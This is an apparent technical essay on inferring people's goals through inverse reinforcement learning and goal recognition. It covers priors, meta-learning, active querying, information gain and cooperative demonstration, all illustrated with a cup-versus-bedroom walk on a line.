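If the recording clearly shows the agent stopping at a goal, that evidence outweighs any moderate prior. If it is unclear whether the agent stopped, two learners with different but reasonable priors can reach opposite conclusions from the same recording. If the recording doesn't show an ending, the learner's answer comes entirely from its prior.

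That can still be useful. If 90% of such walks really do continue to the bedroom, a robot that always guesses the bedroom will be right nine times out of ten. But it will be wrong every time somebody wants the cup at the table, so if one member of the household always drinks her tea there, the robot will guess her goal wrong every day.

### How people infer goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people infer goals as a Bayesian learner would. In their models, a Boltzmann-rational agent receives a small penalty for every step until it reaches its goal. The models differ in which kinds of goals their priors allow. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings in three experiments.

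| Model | What the agent can want | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2 | A goal that may change after any step | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3 | A fixed goal, perhaps with one intermediate goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H | A goal that changes freely, so only the latest step counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot, which the researchers described as an alien, move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused before the dot reached a goal, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. While the path was about equally good for goals A and B, participants gave the two goals similar ratings.

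Participants also took into account the routes the dot had not taken. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a shortcut to B. When the dot went around the wall instead, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest steps suited both goals. Model H ignores earlier steps, so it did not predict this. If the dot then turned towards B, participants quickly switched to B. M2 could account for the turn as a change of goal, but M1 still gave A the higher probability.

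The second experiment showed participants a whole path and asked what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. M1 and M3 did badly because they assume one goal throughout and so gave the same answer for every point on a path. The difference between current and earlier goals matters on the line too. A woman may set out for the bedroom and decide at the table to stay there. Her stopping at cell 3 then shows what she wants now, which is normally what a robot needs to know, but it is weaker evidence of what she wanted at cell 0.

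The third experiment comes closest to containment. Twenty-three participants watched complete paths to a goal and predicted whether the same alien would travel from a new starting point directly or through a particular intermediate point. In some conditions, the direct path around a wall passed through the intermediate point. This is the same ambiguity as between "visit 3, then 6" and "go to 6". Participants did not infer an intermediate goal in these conditions, but they did when the alien detoured through the point. They were more confident when the detour was longer or when they had seen the alien make it from several starting points.

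M3 reproduces this pattern. When the intermediate point lies on the direct path, both explanations predict the same steps, so only the prior distinguishes them. The best-fitting version of M3 gives a 60% prior probability to there being some intermediate goal, but that goal could be on any square of a 17 by 8 grid. Spread evenly over 136 squares, the 60% leaves about 0.4% for each, compared with 40% for no intermediate goal. Any particular intermediate goal therefore starts out about 90 times less likely than none.

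Detours can overcome such a prior. On the line, a woman at cell 4 who only wants to reach cell 6 steps left with probability 0.119, while a woman with an errand at cell 3 steps left with probability 0.881. A detour to cell 3 is therefore 7.4 times as likely with the errand as without it if the walk begins at cell 4, and 55 times as likely if it begins at cell 5, which requires two steps left. Two such walks from cell 5 would raise the probability of the errand from about 1% (odds of 90 to 1 against) to about 97%.

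These experiments support using priors about what kinds of goals people have. They provide little evidence about priors like the nine to one for the bedroom, because the participants had no reason to expect A more than B before the dot moved. *What Are They Up To?* is more relevant to such priors, since it reports that people's prior expectations interact with what they see of an action, and that this interaction varies with the type of intention.

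### Priors learned from related tasks

A robot doesn't have years of experience with people, but it may have demonstrations of other tasks. Xu and colleagues used these to choose a good starting point for IRL. This is a form of *meta-learning*, in which an algorithm trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data.

Let θ stand for the initial parameters of the reward network. For each training task, the algorithm takes a few demonstrations and adjusts the parameters by one or a few steps of ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. It then checks how well the adjusted reward explains other demonstrations of the same task, and changes θ so that this second result improves. With a single step of size α, the objective is

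$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{test}}\!\left(\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\right) .$$

The sum runs over the training tasks, and each loss 𝓛 is the negative log-likelihood of a set of demonstrations. For a new task, the learner starts from θ and takes only a few steps, which keeps the new reward close to the starting point. In a simple linear model, this amounts to finding the most probable reward under a bell-shaped prior centred on θ. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the correspondence is only rough for a deep network.

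On the line, where the gradient is zero for both goals, the starting point alone would decide between the cup and the bedroom.

In the *SpriteWorld* grid, the method did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, while the alternatives overfitted. A network trained from scratch needed at least 20 demonstrations to match it. In the simulated houses, the success rates (in percent) with five demonstrations were as follows.

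| Learner | New tasks, moving an object | New tasks, going to a place | New houses, moving an object | New houses, going to a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| IRL pretrained on the average task | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| Meta-learned start, before any demonstration | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |
| Meta-learned start, after five demonstrations | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

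The second row shows that a prior can make results worse. Pretraining on the same data, but to do well on the average task, gave worse results than no pretraining. The prior helped only when the researchers optimised it for learning new tasks.

The size of the improvement is a little uncertain because the overall success rates Xu and colleagues give for their method, 77.3% and 82.6%, don't match its results on the two kinds of task. With the mix of tasks implied by the other rows of the table, the overall rates would be about 72% and 80%.

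In these tasks, the path to one goal can lie inside the path to another, but the results don't show whether the prior resolved the resulting ambiguity. A robot that mistook "go to the cup" for the beginning of "move the cup to the bed" would still walk to the cup, and the environment would presumably count the task as complete. The high success rates for going to a place could therefore hide this mistake. The demonstrations of moving tasks didn't have this ambiguity because they included picking the object up. A better test would let the robot continue after it reaches the cup and check whether it leaves the cup alone.

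The method also needs demonstrations sorted by task. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) removed this requirement with PEMIRL, the method introduced in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*. They assume that a hidden variable m, such as the position of the goal, distinguishes the tasks. One network estimates m from a demonstration, and another computes the reward from the state, the action and m. The second network could learn to ignore m and produce one average reward for all tasks. To prevent this, the training objective favours rewards that lead to trajectories from which m can be recovered.

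PEMIRL estimates m for demonstrations drawn from its training set, so its prior reflects the mix of tasks in that set rather than frequencies specified in advance. If 90% of the training walks went to the bedroom, the learned prior would favor the bedroom by roughly nine to one, as in the example, even if the next household had different habits.

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on four simulated control problems, giving it a single demonstration of each new task. Its policy did about as well as the imitation methods they compared it with. Inferring a reward helped when they changed the environment after the demonstration. In a maze where they moved the barrier to the other side, an agent trained on PEMIRL's reward scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4, while the other methods scored about −29. With a simulated four-legged robot that had two disabled legs, PEMIRL scored 153, the expert scored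 331, and the other methods scored below zero.

The tasks within each problem differed in the position of the goal or the direction of travel. In the maze, the reward measured the distance to the goal, so the best behaviour was to get there and stay. A demonstration of this behaviour ends at the goal, and Yu and colleagues did not test demonstrations that stop partway there.

### What the same person wanted before

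An observer who sees the same person repeatedly can learn her preferences directly. Most methods for goal recognition allow for a prior but in practice treat all goals as equally likely, according to Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2021), in *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition*. They estimate the prior by counting how often their recogniser identifies each goal in earlier episodes:

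$$P(G)=\frac{k+C_G}{k\,n+\sum_{G'}C_{G'}} .$$

C_G is the count for goal G, n is the number of candidate goals, and k is a small number of imaginary extra episodes for each goal, set to 1 in the experiments. The extra episodes keep a goal the woman has never pursued from getting a prior of zero. If she went to the bedroom 18 times and to the cup twice, and the recogniser identified each goal correctly, the bedroom's prior would be 19/22, or 86%.

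The researchers combined this prior with Pereira and colleagues' landmark score and tested it on four standard planning problems. For each problem they generated ten earlier episodes per candidate goal. In one version the agent always had the same goal. In the other it chose a favourite goal half the time and otherwise tended to choose similar goals. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the true goal was among those with the highest probability.

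| Problem and share of actions visible | Equal priors | Learned prior, agent with a favourite | Learned prior, agent with one goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Blocks-World*, 10% | 21.9 | 43.9 | 67.9 |
| *Logistics*, 10% | 62.2 | 79.6 | 100 |
| *Blocks-World*, 70% | 80.9 | 86.9 | 97.8 |
| *Blocks-World*, 100% | 100 | 65.6 | 100 |

The prior helped most when the recogniser had observed little of the behaviour. But in *Blocks-World*, where the task is to stack blocks, it reduced accuracy from 100% to 65.6% when every action was visible and the agent's goals varied. Gusmão and colleagues don't discuss this drop, but another of their results suggests a cause. With equal priors, an average of 1.5 goals shared the highest probability, and a tie counted as correct if it included the true goal. With the learned prior, the recogniser nearly always returned one goal. So the prior probably broke ties, often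 in favour of the wrong goal.

The method of counting may have made this worse. When several goals tie and one of them is correct, the procedure adds one to the count of every goal in the tie. Suppose the woman makes 100 complete walks on the line, 90 to the bedroom and 10 to the cup. A walk to the cup completes only the cup's landmarks, but a walk to the bedroom completes the landmarks of both goals. The cup gets a count of 100 and the bedroom 90, so the estimated prior for the cup is 53%, although she prefers the bedroom nine to one.

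Something similar may have happened in *Blocks-World*, the only one of the four problems in which the estimated prior for the agent with a favourite goal was further from the truth with all actions visible than with 70% visible. Counting the true goals of earlier episodes instead would avoid the error on the line. The procedure already requires those goals, because it counts an episode only if the recogniser's answer included the true one.

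The planning problems were not designed to test containment, but the ties in *Blocks-World* raise the same difficulty. On the line, the landmark score's bias towards the nearer goal would also lower a correct 90% prior for the bedroom to 84% after three steps.

### What the demonstrator says

Language can supply a prior for the task at hand. If the woman says "take the cup to the bedroom" and the learner understands her, it doesn't need to know her habits. Fu and colleagues studied this situation in the simulated houses.

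*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a pretrained language model to decide which parts of the state should matter. In the experiments, a robot arm hands over a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The state is 19 numbers describing positions and the gripper's orientation. When someone demonstrates a curved path and says "stay away from the laptop", the language model marks the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant and the rest as irrelevant.

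The learner could then delete the irrelevant numbers, but a mistake by the language model would remove something it needed. Instead, Hwang and colleagues add a penalty to the usual IRL loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\bigl|r(s^{(j)}\mid \ell)-r(s\mid \ell)\bigr| .$$

Here ℓ is the instruction, and m_j is 1 if the language model labels the j-th number in the state relevant and 0 otherwise. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is s with random noise in that number. The penalty grows if changing a number labeled irrelevant changes the reward, so the network learns to ignore that number. Because this is only a penalty, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong label.

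The researchers measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two trajectories. Their method did up to 15% better than a network that received the instruction only as an extra input, and it needed up to 4.7 times less data. Deleting the numbers marked irrelevant worked well when the marks were perfect but poorly when the language model made them. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences, the gap between the chosen trajectories and the best available ones was 45% smaller with the learned reward than with the comparison network.

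Real instructions are often vague, so a second language model is used to complete them. It receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same end points. If somebody says only "stay away" and the arm curves around the table, the model should add "from the table". It produced the intended instruction in 76% of cases. With the completed instructions, the share of marked numbers that were relevant rose from 53% to 71%, while the share of relevant numbers that were marked fell from 91% to 88%.

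This method would not resolve a vague instruction on the line. Suppose the woman says "get it" and walks from cell 0 to cell 3. Her walk is already the shortest path between those cells, so the language model has no difference to explain. The comparison also uses the end of the recording as the end of the shortest path, so it can't show whether she meant to go further, which is what the learner has to find out. In the experiments, every demonstration delivered the mug from a start to a goal, and the uncertainty was about how the robot should move on the way.

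A pretrained language model might also provide a rough estimate of how often people take cups to bedrooms. The nine-to-one ratio in the example could come from such an estimate, but Hwang and colleagues did not use their models to produce one.

### When the prior is wrong

The main objection to relying on a prior is that more data cannot correct it while the two goals remain tied, although statisticians often defend a doubtful prior by saying that enough data will. Suppose one learner gives the bedroom a probability of 90% and another gives the cup 90%. If every recording shows the three steps to cell 3 but not the ending, the learners will never move closer together, however many recordings they watch, and at least one of them is badly wrong.

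A wrong prior is also hard to notice. The learner's predictions for the first three steps are correct under either goal, so its model fits the recordings perfectly. A designer who tests the model on more recordings of the same kind will not find the error.

The learner can at least avoid hiding the problem by reporting the whole posterior instead of a single goal. The participants in the maze experiments did this when they divided their ratings between A and B. Gusmão and colleagues' recogniser also produces probabilities. Xu and colleagues' method returns one reward, though they suggest a more fully Bayesian version as future work. But "90% bedroom" can still mislead someone who assumes the percentage came from the demonstration. Reporting the likelihood ratio as well would help. A ratio of 1 would mean that the 90% came entirely from the prior, while a ratio of 9 in favour of the bedroom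 would mean that the learner started at even odds and reached 90% by observing the woman's behaviour.

Honest reporting doesn't correct the prior, however. Correcting it takes data in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, such as recordings with reliable endings or walks from other starting points. At cell 4, a step left is 7.4 times as probable if the woman wants the cup as it is if she wants the bedroom. A learner that started by giving the bedroom a 90% probability would give the cup 45% after one such walk, 86% after two and 98% after three, provided she wants the same thing each time.

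If her goal changes from day to day, these walks show how often she wants each goal, which gives the robot an accurate prior for the next ambiguous recording. The robot can use that prior to work out how often it will be wrong if it guesses. But to find out what she wants today, it has to see her do something that distinguishes the goals, or ask her.

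## The third answer: ask the demonstrator, or change the situation

A learner that can interact with the woman can ask her to start somewhere else, rearrange the flat before she sets off, or ask her what she wants, instead of recording the same three steps again. Some of these options would reveal nothing about her goal and others would nearly identify it, so it helps to estimate how useful each would be before choosing one.

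### What one observed step is worth

The usual estimate is the *expected information gain*, the amount by which a query reduces the learner's uncertainty about the goal on average. Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. A learner that thinks the cup and the bedroom equally likely has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a learner that puts 90% on the bedroom has 0.47 bits. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for rewards and trajectories. For a goal g, a query q and an answer o, it becomes

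$$\text{EIG}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{o\mid g,q}\bigl[\log_2 p(o\mid g,q)-\log_2 p(o\mid q)\bigr] .$$

This is the learner's uncertainty about what she will do, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew her goal. That remaining uncertainty comes only from the noise in her choices.

On the line without a terminal action, suppose a learner that gives the two goals even odds asks the woman to begin at cell 1 and watches one step. She goes right with probability 0.881 whatever her goal, so the uncertainty about the step is 0.53 bits. Knowing her goal would not reduce this uncertainty, so the learner gains 0 bits of information about her goal from watching the step.

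At cell 4, the cup lies to the left and the bedroom to the right. The learner now considers both directions equally likely, so it has 1 bit of uncertainty about her next step. Knowing her goal would reduce this to 0.53 bits, so observing one step gives the learner 0.47 bits of information about her goal.

| Starting cell | Probability of a step right, if she wants the cup | Probability of a step right, if she wants the bedroom | Expected information gain |
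|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 bits |
| 4 or 5 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.47 bits |
| 7 or higher | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0 bits |

In the last row, the woman starts beyond the bedroom, so the path to the bedroom lies inside the path to the cup, instead of the reverse. For comparison, a woman at cell 3 who has a terminal action reveals 0.64 bits with her next choice.

Later answers give less information than the first. Two separate first steps from cell 4 give 0.69 bits in total, of which the second adds only 0.21. The amount also depends on the prior. If the learner already puts 90% probability on the bedroom, one step from cell 4 gives 0.19 bits, because the learner already expects the most likely answer.

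Starting the demonstrator at cell 5 also separates "visit 3, then 6" from "go to 6", which a terminal action could not do. She goes left for the errand and right for the plain trip, so the gain is again 0.47 bits. She also goes left if she only wants the cup, so to distinguish that goal from the errand, the learner has to keep watching and see whether she ends at cell 3 or turns round.

The calculation assumes that the bedroom goal only requires her to be there. If her goal is to carry the cup there, as in the simulated houses, starting her somewhere else doesn't help, because she has to fetch the cup first. But the learner could put the cup in the bedroom before she starts. She would then stay where she is if she wanted the cup in the bedroom, since it's already there, but walk to the bedroom if she wanted to be at the cup.

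### Choosing the surroundings

The learner can also keep her start at cell 0 and change the flat, for example by opening a passage that leads from cell 0 to the bedroom in four steps and avoids the table. She then takes the passage with probability 0.787 if she wants the bedroom, and steps right with the same probability if she wants the cup. Her first step now gives 0.42 bits of information about her goal. A step right, which was previously no evidence for either goal, favours the cup by 7.4 to 1.

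Amin and Singh built a theory around this kind of change, dividing reward ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational unidentifiability* concerns rewards that no experiment could tell apart. Two rewards are equivalent, in their terms, if both make the same policies optimal in every environment with the same states, and they prove that this happens exactly when one reward is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. They also include the zero reward here, because it is consistent with any behaviour. *Experimental unidentifiability* covers the remaining cases, in which two rewards explain the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in some environment.

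The cup and the bedroom are of the second kind. Potential shaping is too, because a shaped reward can lead to different behaviour once the transitions change.

In one of their examples, a case of containment, an agent in a small grid always takes a shortest path to a square x, and passes through a square y when y lies on such a path. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from y. In a second layout of the walls, its route shows that y is rewarding. In a third, it prefers y if reaching x takes 11 steps or more and reaching y takes 4 or fewer, so the learner can infer something about how the two rewards compare.

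Their strongest theorem assumes that the learner can choose any transitions it likes. It then proceeds in two stages.

1. The learner pairs up the places and builds an environment in which the agent can either stay in one place of a pair forever or move to the other. The agent's choice shows which of the two pays more. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the list of candidates for the best place. The same procedure finds the worst place.
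2. In every other place, the learner offers a choice between staying and a gamble, which leads to the worst place with probability α and to the best place otherwise. If the agent gambles, the place is worth no more than the gamble. The learner then adjusts α by binary search, for all places at the same time.

If the best place has reward 1 and the worst has reward 0, the reward of any other place is 1 − α, where α is the value at which the agent is indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of places and ε is the permitted error. For the seven places of the flat and an error of 0.01, twelve experiments are enough: three to find the best place, three to find the worst, and six to narrow down α by repeatedly halving its range.

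This result is remarkable for a problem that many papers describe as hopelessly ambiguous, but it depends on strong assumptions. The agent must be optimal, and the learner must see the agent's full policy in each experiment. The learner must also be able to choose the probability with which the agent is sent to the worst place in the flat. Amin and Singh consider such control unrealistic.

Their second theorem is closer to what a robot could do. The learner has a fixed list of possible environments. In each round it picks the one whose least helpful answer would still rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards. Further experiments have diminishing value, as with the two steps from cell 4, and because of this property (*submodularity*), the greedy choice is provably nearly as good as planning the whole series. After at most n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the total volume, the greedy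 strategy comes within ε of the reduction that the best strategy can guarantee with n. If ε is 1% of V, that is at most 4.6 times as many experiments.

They tested this with simulated agents in 10 by 10 mazes whose walls the learner could place. One square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave 0. With a single maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and settings left an error above 5 in the reward of some square. With 25 mazes chosen greedily, the largest error fell to 0.27 on average, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of drawing mazes at random. The greedy learner reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. These figures are for the easier case, where the learner sees the full policy.

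### Choosing where a noisy demonstrator starts

In *active IRL*, the learner usually chooses only the state in which the demonstrator acts next, without changing the environment. In most older methods, it requests a single action. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) review these methods in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and show how each can fail.

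Lopes and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009 with a method that queries the state where the learner is most uncertain about the demonstrator's action probabilities. But the learner may be unsure of the probabilities while knowing which action is best. In an example by Bajgar and colleagues, one action in the first state is worth 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1. In the second state, two actions are each worth 2 or 3, and the learner doesn't know which is better. The 2009 method scores the first state at 1.0 and the second at 0.86, so it requests an action in the first state, where the answer can't change what a robot should do.

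In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed querying the state from which the robot's current policy risks losing the most value. But that loss may come from a mistake the robot makes later, in another state. Suppose the woman has a terminal action and wants the bedroom, but the robot acts as if she wanted the cup. It loses 7 whether it starts from cell 0, 1, 2 or 3. If those are the only possible starts, this measure gives no reason to prefer cell 3, even though it is the only one where her next action would reveal much.

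A third rule, from Kweon and colleagues (2023), selects starting states for whole trajectories by adding up how unpredictable the demonstrator's actions are at each step. Suppose the flat has a balcony whose door locks behind her. Nothing she does there makes any difference, so she steps left or right at random. Five steps on the balcony score 5 bits under this rule but 0 bits under expected information gain, which subtracts the randomness in her actions. In a test grid with a similar trap, which the researchers call a jail, the rule chose the jail every time and the learner never learned anything useful.

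Bajgar and colleagues propose two measures. *Reward-EIG* is the expected information gain about the reward. *PAC-EIG* is the expected information gain about the quality of the robot's policy, where each planned action counts as correct, approximately correct or not correct. If the learner already knows that the robot should go on to the bedroom but not how much the demonstrator values it, only Reward-EIG favours more queries.

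PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A policy meets this standard if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it loses no more than ε compared with the best policy. The researchers prove that as long as no policy meets it, some state exists in which one more observed action brings at least

$$\text{EIG}_{\min}=\frac{\delta\,(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon})^2}{4|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}$$

of information. Here |S| and |A| count the states and actions, and β is 1/λ. The initial uncertainty is finite, so dividing it by this minimum gives an upper limit on the expected number of queries.

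They present this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with a noisy demonstrator, but the limit on the number of queries is very loose. For the flat, with seven places, two actions, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, a learner that accepts a loss of 1 and a 10% risk of exceeding it could need up to about 1.9 million queries. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure finishes, but we need the experiments to tell how quickly.

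In the grid with the jail, where each query returned a whole trajectory, both measures led to an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs. In random 10 by 10 grids with two possible starting places, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the robot will visit often reached zero loss by the 50th single-action query. Plain PAC-EIG did about as well there as Reward-EIG and Brown's older rule, so the improvement came from the weighting. In random 8 by 8 grids where the robot could start anywhere, Brown's rule did about as well as both new measures.

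The learner can request one step or a whole walk. In the earlier paper that supplied the formula for information gain, Bajgar and colleagues found that a learner learns more from a trajectory than from a single action, but more still from as many single actions as the trajectory has steps (8.8 on average), each in a well-chosen state. So the choice depends on how much effort each kind of answer takes. Driving a simulator for a minute is easier than labelling hundreds of unrelated snapshots. On the line, the case for single steps is strong, because a walk from cell 0 to cell 3 contains three steps that give no information, while one step from cell 4 gives almost half a bit.

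### Rewards that still work elsewhere

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also change the environment, but with a noisy demonstrator and a fixed list of available dynamics. They seek a reward that leads to good behaviour in all of these environments, and judge it by the environment where the resulting behaviour is worst. Their example is a laboratory that can easily change the position, mass or friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

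Each environment reveals some aspects of the reward and hides others. The method first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate. It then selects the environment that would reveal the most about the aspects that are still uncertain, gets a demonstration there, and repeats.

After this warm-up, the worst-case loss shrinks as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds roughly halves the loss. The length of the list affects the warm-up but not this rate. The guarantee also covers environments outside the list, with an extra loss for any aspect of the reward that no listed environment reveals, which more demonstrations can't remove. If every available start on the line is to the left of the cup, the difference in reward between the cup and the bedroom is one such aspect.

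The paper reports that active selection reduces the number of demonstrations needed by up to a factor of five. In a test with 100 random mazes, it did as well with 20 trajectories as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100. But this version skipped the warm-up, so the paper's guarantee doesn't cover it. The version with the warm-up caught up only after about 60 trajectories. Villin and colleagues think their warm-up is longer than necessary, which is plausible.

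The benefit also depends on how much the environments differ. When all ten environments in a set revealed the same information, choosing among them gave no advantage. When they differed irregularly, the worst loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations was 0.13 for selection without the warm-up, 0.14 with it, 0.17 for an earlier method that also chooses environments, and 0.20 for cycling through the list.

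The active method often selected mazes in which the agent could reach none of the goals. The line example shows how blocking a goal can help. Suppose a wall blocks the way from cell 3 to cell 4, the woman knows this, and an episode lasts at most twenty steps. If she wants the bedroom, no step helps her reach it, and the model predicts that she wanders at random. If she wants the cup, she still steps right with probability 0.881. Three steps to the right from cell 0 now favour the cup by 5.5 to 1. A real person who wanted the bedroom would probably complain about the wall, and that would tell us even more about her goal.

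### Telling the demonstrator what is unclear

In most active IRL, the learner chooses a situation without telling the demonstrator why. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu present Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, a method in which the robot explains what it is unsure about.

This method addresses a different ambiguity from containment. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The cup's distance from a laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't mind how close the cup gets to the laptop or was too busy to pay attention. The method compares the variation in each feature, such as the distance to the laptop, with the variation expected when people do or don't attend to that feature. If a feature seems neglected, the robot tells the person it is uncertain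 how to handle it and asks for new demonstrations. It then gives the new demonstrations more weight for the neglected feature and the old ones more weight for the rest.

This method would miss the problem on the line. Every recording there stops at cell 3, three cells short of the bedroom. The lack of variation would suggest that the woman controls this distance carefully, but the recordings can't show whether she cares about it.

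In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, targeted requests generally recovered the reward faster than requests about random features. The user study's results were less clear. Twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand under three conditions: the robot just requested demonstrations, first showed them what it had learned, or named the neglected feature. When the robot named the feature, the score of the learned reward rose by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other two conditions, it fell by 0.018 and 0.016.

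The difference is statistically significant, but most of it seems to come from the weighting. Without the weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation also lowered the score, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the remaining differences were not significant. But the weighting is justified only after an explanation, because without one the robot can't determine what the person was attending to. People who had only watched the robot often misjudged which feature it had got wrong.

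Explanations didn't have two other hoped-for effects. Participants didn't find the task any easier with them, and didn't prefer them. Five liked the explanation best, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study didn't test how well the detection works with real people.

### Demonstrators who want to be understood

A person who knows that a robot is learning from her may help it without being asked. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. They prove that the behavior that would be best if the human were alone can be suboptimal in this game. She may do better to take a detour that makes her goal obvious, because the robot will then serve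 her better.

People do seem to behave this way. In the two experiments in Ho and colleagues' *Showing versus Doing*, participants asked to show someone a task behaved differently from participants who only had to do it, as the researchers' model predicted. Standard IRL algorithms also learned more from the participants who were showing the task, even though these algorithms assume that the demonstrator is only doing it.

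In that model, a teacher prefers demonstrations that would lead an ordinary observer to the right goal:

$$P_{\text{show}}(\tau\mid g)\propto P(g\mid\tau)^{\alpha} .$$

P(g | τ) is the observer's posterior probability that g is the true goal after seeing τ, and α sets how strongly the teacher prefers clear demonstrations. A learner that knows it is being taught uses this expression as its likelihood, instead of the probability that the teacher would take those steps for her own purposes.

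On the line, this can break the tie without a terminal action. Suppose the woman can hand over either a recording that stops at cell 3 or one that continues to cell 6. An ordinary observer who starts with even odds gives each goal 50% after the short recording and is certain of the bedroom after the long one. With α = 1, her choices are as follows.

| Recording | Probability that she shows it, if she wants the cup | Probability that she shows it, if she wants the bedroom |
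|---|---|---|
| Stops at cell 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Continues to cell 6 | 0 | 2/3 |

The short recording is now three times as probable if she wants the cup, which raises the probability that she wants it from 50% to 75%. With α = 2 the ratio is 5. Her steps haven't changed, so the new evidence comes from the longer recording she could have shown but didn't. In the same way, a listener who hears "I ate some of the biscuits" infers that a few are probably left.

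The inference fails if she had no such choice. If the camera stores only three steps, or if she doesn't know that anyone is learning from her, the correct ratio is still 1. A learner that wrongly assumes she is teaching multiplies the odds by 3 with every short recording. After five recordings, its odds would be 243 to 1 in favour of the cup, even though the recordings don't favour either goal.

Helpful people also talk. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, combine words and actions in one likelihood. Their model assumes that a person with a goal works out a plan for herself and her assistant, carries out her own part, and sometimes mentions a few of the planned actions. A language model estimates how probable her exact words are, given the actions she might be referring to. After T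 time steps, leaving out factors that don't depend on the goal, the probability of a goal g and a joint plan π is proportional to

$$P(g,\pi)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(u_t\mid s_t,\pi)\,P(a_t^{h}\mid s_t,\pi) ,$$

where u_t is what she said at time t, if anything, and a_t^h is what she did.

Suppose the woman walks to cell 3 and says, "Can you get the door?" The steps still have the same probability under both goals. But if she would say this in 20% of walks to the bedroom and 1% of walks to the cup, the words alone favour the bedroom by 20 to 1. They are informative, even though they don't mention the bedroom, because only a plan for the bedroom includes a closed door.

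Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why the formula leaves out the assistant's own actions. If the robot had stood still so far and treated this as part of the woman's plan, it would conclude that her goal is one she can reach without help. On the line that goal is the cup, so the robot would keep the door shut because it hadn't opened it yet.

They tested the method in a puzzle with locked doors, keys and four coloured gems, and in a simulated household. In one household task, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for forks and knives, and the assistant has to work out how many to bring. The method inferred goals more accurately and helped more than GPT-4V (a general model for images and text), a literal reading of the instructions, or inference from the actions alone. Its judgements were also close to those of human raters. The comparison with GPT-4V dates from 2024, so it is weak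 evidence about current models.

### What can go wrong with a question

Asking questions takes up the demonstrator's time, though not much on the line. If the learner keeps requesting first steps from cell 4 until one direction leads the other by two, it needs 2.5 requests on average and reaches 98% confidence. The time matters more when each demonstration takes a skilled operator several minutes. Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what the robot would do without an answer.

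The informative situation may be impossible to arrange. Nobody can ask a driver to begin in the middle of a skid, and a learner that works from old recordings can't request new demonstrations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. In a simulated moon landing, the learner chose each start from 100 states sampled from expert data, and the expert demonstrated ten steps from there. The learner did substantially better than with random starts. Choosing from states that experts have visited keeps the requests realistic, but it fails in the worst case of containment. If all earlier recordings stop at the cup, the list contains only cells 0 to 3, and without a terminal action, every start on it would give 0 bits of information. The learner can at least calculate that none of its available questions will help, and stop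 asking.

The calculation can also mislead, because it covers only the goals that the learner has thought of. Suppose the learner considers the cup at cell 3 and a front door at cell −1, but has overlooked the bedroom. A start at cell 1 then seems worth 0.47 bits, because the two goals lie on opposite sides, while a start at cell 4 seems worth nothing, because both lie to the left. So the learner would avoid the one part of the line where the woman could surprise it by walking right.

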